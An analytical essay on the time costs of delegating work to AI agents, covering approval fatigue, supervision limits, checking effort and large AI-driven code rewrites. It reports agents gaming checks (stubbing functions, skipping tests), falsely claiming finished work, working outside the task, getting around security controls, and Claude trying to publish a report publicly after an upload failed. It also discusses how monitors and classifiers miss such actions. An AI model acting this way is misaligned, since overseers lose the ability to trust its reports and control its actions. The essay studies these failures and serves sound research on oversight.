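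On short tasks with online tools, agents solved 40% if they never learned a missing goal, 78% if they learned it after a tenth of the steps, and 50% if they learned it after three tenths. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly and still helped a little at the halfway point. These figures come from small groups, with only 18 combinations of task and model for the missing goals. On code repair, agents that learned the goal near the end still solved 71%, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. On simulated office work, it made no reliable difference when agents learned the goal.

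When Gulati and colleagues let three models decide for themselves when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked did so on average 43% and 50% of the way through, which is late for a question about the goal. Newer models have replaced all three, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

The Upwork experiment also supports asking questions early. Both models did much better when they had to finish asking before they began to code than when they could ask at any time. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), where a simulated user revealed the requirements gradually and criticised the work along the way, the strongest models solved roughly half as many coding tasks as they did with full instructions. A short round of questions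 at the start therefore seems better than questions spread throughout the task, and it also lets the user answer before she has turned to something else.

### What people do after answering

Nearly all of these experiments used simulated users, who don't get tired and don't change how they treat the result. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 180 real people who used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before it answered. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

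People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. The questions may not be the only cause, since this group also received recommendations that matched their answers, but an agent that asks good questions will normally tailor its recommendations to the answers too.

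Users were especially likely to miss errors in the part of the decision that a question had covered. For instance, an assistant might ask whether someone wants to install a smart lock themselves, then recommend one that suits their answer but arrives after the deadline. The user remembers discussing the installation and doesn't check the date. So besides taking a few seconds to answer, a question may make a user feel understood and let through an error she would otherwise have caught.

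## The cost of watching and approving an agent's actions

Even after a good briefing, a user has to supervise the agent while it works. She answers its approval prompts, tries to keep track of what it is doing and, if she runs several agents, switches between them. The break-even examples allowed 4 minutes of supervision for an hour-long task and 2 minutes for a shorter one. That is enough time to answer a few prompts without much thought, but far too little to read everything.

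### How people answer approval prompts

An approval prompt is harder to answer properly than most clarifying questions. A user usually knows which customers a report is for, but when an agent asks to run a shell command, she has to work out what the command would do, whether the task needs it and what it might damage. That may take half a minute, while clicking "yes" without checking takes a second.

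Users of Claude Code accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve commands reflexively. That may well be true, but the figure alone can't prove it, because a perfectly attentive user would also accept 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were fine.

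The figure for plans shows at least that users don't agree to everything. A plan is written in ordinary language and mostly concerns what to build, which users tend to decide themselves. Rejecting one also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't carried it out yet. So people may reject more plans simply because they find more in them to change.

Many users avoid some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

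Approval fatigue is the decline in attention from answering many approval prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term and reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. The increase to 97% might reflect growing fatigue, better agents or a different mix of users.

### What 1,053 testers let through

To measure how carefully people read approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which they should have rejected, in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

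The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and missed 6 that they stopped, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, or the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

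Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result in a post announcing that the classifier would replace approval prompts by default. The testers were also not working on their own projects. People whose own work is at risk have more reason to read a prompt, so real users may do better than 13.6%, but real dangers are often less obvious than the ones in the study.

The post gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

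Approval prompts take a lot of time for the protection they give if users catch dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6%. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a figure invented for this example, and that a user takes 5 seconds to answer each prompt. She would spend about 10 hours answering prompts for each dangerous command she stopped. At the early rate of 17% she would spend about 8 hours, and at the later rate of 5% about 28. Whether the protection is worth that time depends on the damage the command would have done. Reading each prompt for 20 seconds would take four times as long, so she would have to catch more than 54% of the dangerous commands to stop more of them per hour.

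### Staying aware of what the agent is doing

Even a user who reads every permission prompt sees only the actions that need approval. To know whether the agent is approaching the task sensibly, she has to follow the rest of its work. In the study of Claude Code sessions described earlier, Anthropic found that each user instruction led to about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that output takes 10 minutes at 240 words a minute. A typical session has about four such rounds, so reading everything would take around 40 minutes.

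She could instead leave the agent alone and step in only when something goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people are bad at this. The paper deals mainly with industrial plants, where designers had automated normal operation and left a human operator to watch for faults and take over if necessary. Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder.

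Part of the problem is that an operator who used to run the plant by hand, but now only monitors it, gradually becomes inexperienced through lack of practice. But faults require unusual actions, so the person taking over needs more skill than average. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Experienced programmers who now supervise coding agents may be in a similar position.

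An operator who takes over also needs to know what state the plant is in. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A developer whose agent fails after two hours of work has to catch up in the same way before she can fix anything.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants sometimes required operators to keep a log so that they would stay attentive, but people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are". People seem to click through approval prompts in much the same way. Alarms help, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm system fails.

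Close supervision can also cancel the benefit of automation. Bainbridge described a study in which performance was worse with computer assistance because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. A developer who mentally writes every function before reading the agent's version likewise adds checking to the work she already does.

Bainbridge's argument applies less to tasks that can safely stop. If a plant is simple and cheap to shut down, it can shut down automatically when something goes wrong, which gives the operator time to think. An aircraft can't simply stop in flight. Most coding work is like the plant, since the user can halt the agent and spend an hour reading, but an agent halfway through changing a live database is more like the aircraft.

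### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They think that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the usual design of these agents makes people worse at overseeing them.

On this account, the user has to pursue her own goal while also checking that the agent acts safely. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can review them. A long run of routine approvals encourages quick judgements, and it is hard to switch to careful analysis mid-task. Meanwhile, she does less of the work that would keep her knowledge fresh, so over the months she becomes less able to tell good output from bad.

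Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals such as user approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make careful review even less likely. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 910 clearly dangerous commands, which suggests that approvals could be a misleading training signal.

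The same experiment gives some support to the idea that overseeing an agent wears people down, because detection was much lower after 50 prompts. It can't show whether people lose skill over months. For evidence of that, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing essays is quite different from reviewing shell commands, so this evidence is only suggestive.

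People reject 39% of plans, so they do still disagree with agents, which counts against the broadest version of the claim. They may be relying on the plan too much, however. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Someone who believes this will read the plan carefully and then approve the commands with little scrutiny, which is roughly the pattern in Anthropic's data. But agents don't always follow the plan. At Anthropic, when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.

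The missed commands may also reflect a reasonable choice to check less. In the models of Lijo and of Huang and colleagues, a sensible person checks less when errors are rare. A user who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect that the next one is harmless too. If she has chosen to check less, she should be able to check carefully again when a command touches customer data, but she may not be able to if hours of approving have worn her out. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying what the testers had at stake, which was nothing throughout Anthropic's study.

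Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. The users who reject plans but approve commands with little scrutiny may already be adapting, though not very safely.

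Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular breaks, practice without AI, and asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention, as Anthropic essentially did with its testers. Most of these measures take more of people's time, so they would make fewer tasks worth delegating. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may also dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

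### How many agents one person can run

A user whose agent can work alone for a while may start a second one. Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can manage at once "fan-out". In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working well again.

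$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

The fraction is the number of other robots the person can attend to while one robot works alone. The 1 stands for that robot.

Suppose a developer's coding agents each work for 12 minutes before they need her, and she takes 3 minutes to read what an agent has done and reply. Her fan-out, the number of agents she can direct at once, is 12/3 + 1 = 5. Each agent takes up a fifth of her time. Olsen and Goodrich call this share the robot's "attention demand" in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. With five agents, she has no time left for breaks or her own work.

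For a mixed group, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can be left alone long enough for the person to deal with the others. If one of the developer's five agents needs her every 5 minutes, the group fails this test, because she needs 12 minutes to deal with the other four.

Faster agents don't help once the person directing them has no spare time. Suppose a new model does the same 12 minutes of work in 4. The developer's fan-out falls to 4/3 + 1, or about 2.3. She still completes 20 interactions an hour, and each one leads to the same amount of work, so her output stays the same. To get more done, she needs agents that do more work between interactions or need less of her time at each one.

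In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people guide simulated robots through mazes. When the simplest robots moved three times as fast, the average number a person kept active fell from 2.5 to 0.9. In one set of mazes, people kept 1.5 robots active if the robots stopped at the first obstacle, but 5.1 if the robots could plan a way around it. The effort of dealing with each robot hardly changed, so the gain came almost entirely from how long the robots could work alone.

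How long people leave an agent alone also depends on how much they trust it. Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by letting robots run until they got stuck, but users left them alone for much less time. Users redirected robots when they saw trouble ahead, and set shorter goals than necessary because they didn't trust the robots to solve small problems. An agent that could work for an hour has an effective neglect time of 10 minutes if its user checks on it every 10 minutes.

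### Queues and lost context

The simple formula assumes that the person notices at once when a robot needs her, is free to help, and remembers what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the calculation:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{waiting time}} + 1$$

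A robot may have to wait because the person directing it is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs help. She also needs time to regain context. Olsen and Wood think that interaction time consists of choosing which robot to attend to, recalling its goals and problems, deciding what it should do, and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command takes up little of that time.

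The table adds these delays to the developer's 12-minute agents. The extra minutes are again invented.

| What the calculation includes | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and replying | 3 minutes | 0 | 5 |
| Also 1 minute to regain context | 4 minutes | 0 | 4 |
| Also 1 minute in a queue | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 3.4 |
| Also 1 minute before she notices | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 |

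Three minutes of delay reduce the number of agents she can handle from five to three. Even three may be too many, because the delays are likely to grow with each agent she adds. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time, so she should probably leave some of her time free.

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula in a simulation where each operator supervised four drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew their routes by themselves, while the operators replanned when something unexpected happened and commanded the drones to arm and fire. Including waiting time in the formula lowered the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%, mostly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed attention.

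In a highly automated version, where operators dealt mainly with exceptions, the prediction still fell by 36%. Automatically approving an agent's commands may have a similar result. It removes most of the prompts, but a user who rarely sees one may be slow to notice when the agent needs her input.

When a coding agent has to wait for its user, the work is usually just delayed, whereas a drone can miss its target while its operator is busy. An agent that continues without asking is a bigger problem, because it may spend an hour on the wrong approach.

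### Supervising agents at Anthropic

Anthropic's employees use agents far more than most people do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. They conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

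Employees have turned to what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools that make the agents' work easier to see. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a news article about the study. This figure doesn't measure how many hours people spend supervising, and it leaves out supervision outside those sessions, such as reading a finished document. Output per employee also grew, so the larger share of meta-work doesn't mean that delegation has stopped being worthwhile.

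Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. The developer in the example would see the same figure if she ran 20 of her 12-minute agents instead of five, because each would get her attention only once an hour. She would also see it if she ran one agent and checked it once an hour, so the figure doesn't show that people are overloaded.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does little harm unless the work is urgent, but it can make its user feel obliged to respond. One employee described having "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

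### Mental fatigue

There is less evidence on how tiring this work is. *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First* (Jozefiak, 2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced "AI brain fry". People who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue than others and were 19% more likely to report information overload. The answers were self-reported, and workers with a lot to oversee may have had more tiring jobs to begin with. The survey also covered AI oversight in general, not only the work of running several agents.

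Jozefiak, who writes about working with agents, had more than 50 threads open on some days. The work was productive and, for a couple of months, very enjoyable. By the end of each week, though, it felt like a week spent entirely in meetings, and even a strategy game in the evening was too much effort. Most of the work left to Jozefiak was testing, checking and approving what the agents had finished. If each check took one minute, 50 of them would take less than an hour, but Jozefiak attributed much of the tiredness to switching context between decisions.

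## The cost of checking and repairing the result

After an agent reports that it has finished, the user still has to check the work and fix any mistakes. In the break-even example, checking an hour-long task took 12 minutes, more than briefing and supervision together. It could just as easily have taken 2 minutes or 50, depending at least as much on the kind of task as on the agent.

### When checking is cheaper than doing

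A Sudoku can take half an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in about a minute by going through the rows, columns and boxes. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) opens with this example of a generator–verifier gap, which means that verifying a solution is far easier than finding one.

The gap between the effort of producing a result and the effort of checking it is widest for mathematical proofs written in a formal language. A program checks every step, and the user only has to make sure that the theorem is the one she wanted. Tests check software in a similar way, but only for the situations they cover. Other results can be checked by eye. If an agent has rotated 40 photographs, the user can glance at the folder to see whether any are still sideways.

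The gap between the time needed to do a task and the time needed to check it is much smaller for most office work than for a Sudoku. The experts in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark took on average about 27% as long to review the work as to do it, which still leaves a lot of room for savings.

### When checking costs nearly as much

Suppose a manager has an agent pick the best 5 of 60 job applicants. She can read the five applications quickly, but to know whether the agent wrongly rejected somebody, she would have to read the other 55, which is most of the work she delegated. If she reads ten of them at random and the agent made one bad rejection, she has an 82% chance of missing it. A test can't help much either, because the only standard for a good applicant is her own judgement.

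Side effects are hard to check for a different reason. The developer in the date example could see at once that the web page was right. To find the damage to the invoices, she had to think to check them, and she never thought of the file that the accounting program reads. A user can always look in one more place, so it is hard to know when the check is finished.

Unfamiliar code is slow to check even when the reviewer can see all of it, because she has to work out why each line is there, which whoever wrote the code already knows. She may spend ten minutes on a strange-looking line that turns out to be correct, then miss a bug in one that looks ordinary.

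These difficulties often occur together in live systems, meaning software that people already use. Customers come to rely on quirks that no test covers, and nobody can list everything the software must do to be correct. Anthropic met this problem when it rewrote the service through which customers reach its models in another programming language. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week, but the team needed a new way to verify the code before they could trust it.

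### Relearning work one did not do

A user who delegates a task doesn't learn how the result works, as she would by doing it herself, and she may need that knowledge later.

In the 60-minute example, delegation saved the developer an expected 14 minutes. Suppose she would need 40 more minutes to understand the agent's code than her own before she could change it herself. The expected saving then disappears if the chance that she will have to change it herself is above 35%. That chance is close to zero for a script she will run once and delete, but it may well be above 35% for code that a company will use for years.

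She can put off relearning the code by having an agent make the later changes too. But then she learns it only when an agent can't fix a problem, which is probably when the problem is hardest and most urgent. Checking the original work carefully would have taught her part of the code, so some of the time she spends checking saves her time later.

### Measurements of review and rework

Before AI agents were common, *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) measured how 21 programmers spent their time when working with GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as they typed. The programmers watched recordings of their sessions and labelled what they had been doing. They spent about 22% of their time thinking about or verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity. Those suggestions were usually short and concerned code the programmer had just been thinking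 about, whereas an agent may deliver a thousand lines while its user is thinking about something else.

More recently, Microsoft's .NET team used Copilot's coding agent for ten months on the code that runs .NET programs. The agent opened 878 pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody reviews before they become part of the project. The team merged 535 of them, adding more than 95,000 lines. According to a summary by daily.dev, the success rate was 67.9%, presumably excluding requests that were still open.

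These figures count changes rather than hours, but they give an idea of how much review work was spent on rejected changes. If a rejected change takes as long to review as an accepted one, the team did about 1.5 reviews for every change it merged. The number was about 1.2 for cleanup and removal tasks, which had a success rate of 84.7%, and about 1.8 for performance improvements, which had a success rate of 54.5%. The true figures could be lower, since a reviewer can reject an obviously bad change in a minute, or higher, since a reviewer may go through several rounds of corrections before giving up.

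The agent's success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% once it had proper instructions for setting up the project. At those rates, the number of reviews per merged change would fall from 2.4 to 1.4. This improvement is much larger than in the experiments with instruction files, perhaps because an agent that can't build the project also can't test its own work. Part of the improvement may also be due to the team's growing experience with the agent over the ten months.

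About two-thirds of the lines the agent added were tests. Tests should make checking easier, but somebody has to read them too because, as the .NET team warned, an agent's tests may encode incorrect behaviour. In the date example, the agent could have written a test confirming that invoices use the new format. The test would have passed, and a reviewer who looked only at the test results would have been more confident in a mistake.

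The .NET team also found that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it. Hua (2026), in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, expects the same shift in other office work and calls it the "verification bottleneck". Hua's essay is an argument about the future, so the team's experience is better evidence that the shift has already happened somewhere.

### What users report going wrong

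To check efficiently, a user needs some idea of what to look for. Mittal and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Microsoft, studied users' complaints by gathering 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities about AI agents and language models. They looked for delegation failures, which they define as cases where an agent carries out a task differently from how the user expected. This includes falsely claiming to have solved a problem, but not simply being unable to solve it.

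The researchers read posts until they had 120 that described failures and sorted these into categories. A language model then helped them find six more categories in larger samples. The model used all 23 categories to classify the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. On a sample that people had also labelled, nearly everything the model marked as a failure was one, but it missed about a third of the failures.

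| Group of failures | Share of all failures | Most common category in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%) |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Overstepping or misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Working outside the task (7.5%) |
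| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | Claiming unwarranted certainty (3.6%) |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | (single category) |
| Passing a check but missing the point | 1.9% | (single category) |

Departing from the agreed plan accounted for another 11.5%. The researchers paraphrased one user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else."

Some of these failures are easy to notice. A user can see that an agent has been running for an hour without getting anywhere, but has already lost that hour. False reports are harder to catch. One agent reported that it had changed all 15 files, and the user learned only later that it had left one unchanged. To catch this at the time, the user would have had to check all 15, which the report was supposed to make unnecessary.

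Complaints about ignored instructions and plans fell from about 31% of failures to 21% over the 18 months, while the share about stopping and resources grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents got better at following instructions, so people gave them longer tasks, on which the agents could waste more. These are shares of complaints, though, so one can fall just because another rises.

### Serious failures are harder to notice

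Reddit posts can't show how common each failure is, because people choose what to post about. The researchers therefore surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each participant read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 categories. For each one, they said whether it had happened to them and rated how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate again.

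Participants expected the failures they considered more serious to be harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the correlation between average severity and average noticeability was −0.61, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly opposite. Participants rated getting around a security control about 4.2 out of 5 for severity on average, and many thought they could easily miss it. An agent wrongly claiming that it lacked a tool had an average severity of only 1.8.

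If this is right, the failures a user remembers are a poor guide to what she should check for, because she will mostly have noticed the minor ones. A developer who says that nothing bad has happened in six months of delegating may be right, or she may not have looked in the right places. The residual loss is therefore especially hard to estimate from experience.

The correlation is based on opinions about scenarios rather than tests of what people notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and they may have judged some failures to be serious because they seemed hard to notice. Participants who reported experiencing a failure rated it less serious and easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible. They may have learned where to look, but some of the others may also have experienced the same failure without noticing it, and so couldn't report it.

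People also forget many failures. When the researchers first asked for an example of a failure, without prompting, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one. Excessive praise or apology had happened to 13 of the 16 people who rated it, yet nobody had thought of it unprompted. Someone who forgets small failures will also forget the minutes spent fixing them, and may think delegating saves more time than it does.

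### How users repair the damage

Participants also described how they had responded to failures, or would respond. The most common longer-term remedy was changing the instructions, which made up 36% of those they proposed. They tended to restrict the agent's permissions when it had overstepped its authority, and turned to checking its work by hand after false reports or gamed checks. These remedies shift the effort to writing longer instructions, answering more approval prompts or doing more checking.

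People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest permissions, while people who had experienced one more often suggested better instructions or manual checks. That may be because a permission can prevent an agent from deleting files, but can't prevent it from misunderstanding which file the user meant.

One participant's agent changed more than it should have. The participant reviewed all the changes, discarded them and made the intended fix themselves, yet rated the failure as only slightly serious and said they were somewhat likely to delegate again. Another participant didn't use their agent's overcomplicated change and told the agent to stop coding until they had agreed on the scope. They rated the failure as not at all serious and were extremely likely to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues point out that these ratings don't reflect the work the participants described.

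The ratings may still be sensible. With version control, discarding a bad change takes seconds, and without an agent the person would have had to make the fix by hand anyway. They lost only the time spent on briefing, supervision and checking, which in the 60-minute example is a minor loss of 22 minutes. If the agent had sent 300 wrong invoices to customers, the person could not have simply discarded the change, and the repair might have taken longer than the original task.

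The sample also favours people who tolerate agents' mistakes. Mittal and colleagues deliberately recruited frequent users, who would understand the scenarios, so anyone who had given up on agents after a bad experience was unlikely to take part. Two-thirds of the participants were between 25 and 34, and 45% were software engineers. The Reddit posts came mostly from communities interested in coding or in running models at home. The 15.4% figure for running without progress is therefore a share of the complaints in these communities, not of delegated tasks.

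### How Bun's developers checked a million lines

Two software rewrites in 2026 seem to show that checking can take very little effort. One was of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May, for about $165,000. Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers about a year. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns both Bun and Claude, so he had reasons to present the project favourably.

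At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far more than anyone could read. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. These were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could run on the new version unchanged, which Willison (2026) considers a crucial factor in the rewrite. On one version of Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code once it passed every test on all the systems Bun supports.

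The agents did not always pursue the goal as he intended. When he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The code then compiled, but the functions no longer did anything. Before merging, he checked by hand that the tests were running and none had been skipped. Any automatic check that an agent can influence needs some supervision like this. In one of the Reddit complaints, an agent that was supposed to make failing tests pass marked them to be skipped.

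Sumner also had agents review each other's work. At least two examined each change in a separate session, without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and looked only for reasons it was wrong. Another agent applied the corrections. This extensive checking used computing time rather than Sumner's. He read samples of the reviews, compared much of the new code with the old, and changed the instructions when he saw a recurring mistake. After he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, such workarounds stopped within a few hours. Editing each one by hand would have taken much longer.

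He also limited how much his team had to relearn. The Rust code follows the Zig code almost line by line, so people who knew the old version can find their way around the new one. A cleaner design might have produced better code, but his team would have had to learn it from scratch.

### What the tests missed

By July, the team knew of 19 errors that the rewrite had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, a line carried out a step and checked its result. Zig always ran the step, but Rust runs such lines only in the version developers use for debugging, so the step silently disappeared from the finished program. A reader comparing the Zig and Rust code side by side would not have noticed the error without knowing about this difference.

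In another case, Claude left in a placeholder number that lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but apparently no test did.

*仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), a Chinese news article from 机器之心, reports that Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asked why Bun's tests had not caught its old bugs if they were so complete. The tests could show that the new version behaved like the old one in the situations they covered, but not that it was free of bugs. Sumner replied, in effect, that the Rust compiler catches many of the memory errors the tests had missed. He counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new one fixes. But the compiler could not catch the shrunken limit, because a wrong number is still valid Rust.

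Much of the checking also came after the 11-day translation. Sumner's team went through 11 rounds of AI security review and began testing parts of Bun around the clock with random input. By early July these tests had run 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes, which people reviewed. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, noted that there was still no official release on 27 July, 74 days after the merge. That is nearly seven times as long as the translation took, though the team was also improving other things, so not all of this time went on checking.

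Lockwood also found that the number of open pull requests from Bun's automated account had grown from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days, or by about 67 a day. Some may be duplicates or experiments that nobody means to merge. But if people had to review even a tenth of the new ones, they would have about seven more reviews a day.

But the new version was already in wide use. Sumner says that Anthropic's coding agent had been running on it since 17 June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison found signs of an unreleased Bun version in his own copy of the agent. Millions of ordinary sessions are a good test of common features but a weaker test of rare ones.

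### How GitHub checked its Copilot rewrite

GitHub used agents to move the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks. Toub (2026), the engineer who drove the project, argues in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents. He said the project took about $120,000 in computing and three weeks of his own time, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

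While Sumner replaced everything at once, GitHub replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases along the way. If something broke, the cause was probably in the component that had just changed, which should have made repairs much easier. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) lists 128 pull requests, with automated testing and human review.

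That comes to an average of 6,250 lines per pull request. At an assumed rate of 400 lines an hour for careful review, reading everything would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. To finish in three 40-hour weeks, Toub would have had to read almost two lines a second and do nothing else. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that teammates also reviewed the work, but that no human read all 800,000 lines. The quoted cost leaves out the teammates' review time too.

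### Why rewrites are unusually easy to check

Both projects had a working program to imitate, so an agent could compare its version with the old one as often as needed without asking anyone what the software should do. Bun's developers had also built up their tests over about five years, and Sumner's $165,000 doesn't include that work. A developer who starts a new program has neither advantage, and would have to write the tests herself or have an agent write them and then check the agent's tests.

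Engineer's Codex points out that agents tend to miss the old program's hidden behaviour, which tests are also least likely to cover. Anthropic's engineers dealt with this in their own migration by checking the new service against the existing one, while teams of agents found and fixed the differences. This can reveal undocumented quirks if they come up during the comparison.

The same method works on a small scale, as when the developer compares her invoices before and after a change. In a rewrite, any difference could be a mistake, but most tasks are supposed to change something. She wanted the web page to change and the invoices to stay the same. A program can list both differences in a second, but she still has to decide which is a mistake.

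## Whether delegation saves time overall

Nobody can check Sumner's estimate that three engineers would have needed a year to rewrite Bun by hand, because nobody did it that way. Most claims about time saved with AI have the same weakness, because a person does the task once, with or without AI, and has to guess how long the other way would have taken. A randomised trial avoids this guess by randomly assigning the tasks on which people may use AI and comparing average times. Those averages include all the time spent briefing the AI and supervising, checking and repairing its work, but not the harm from errors that surface later.

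### METR's 2025 trial

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known trial in the first half of 2025, when coding agents were much weaker than they are now (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

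The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported their own working time, including any changes a reviewer asked for. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, so a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. The developers had expected such a task to take 76 minutes with AI, and after the study they believed it had taken 80. Economists and machine-learning researchers had predicted about 61 or 62 minutes.

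Being allowed to use a tool shouldn't slow down people who know when it helps, because they can choose not to use it when it doesn't. The developers therefore seem to have misjudged when AI would save time, and used it for some tasks that were quicker by hand.

### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew more about, which fits the break-even inequality because they could do those tasks quickly without AI.

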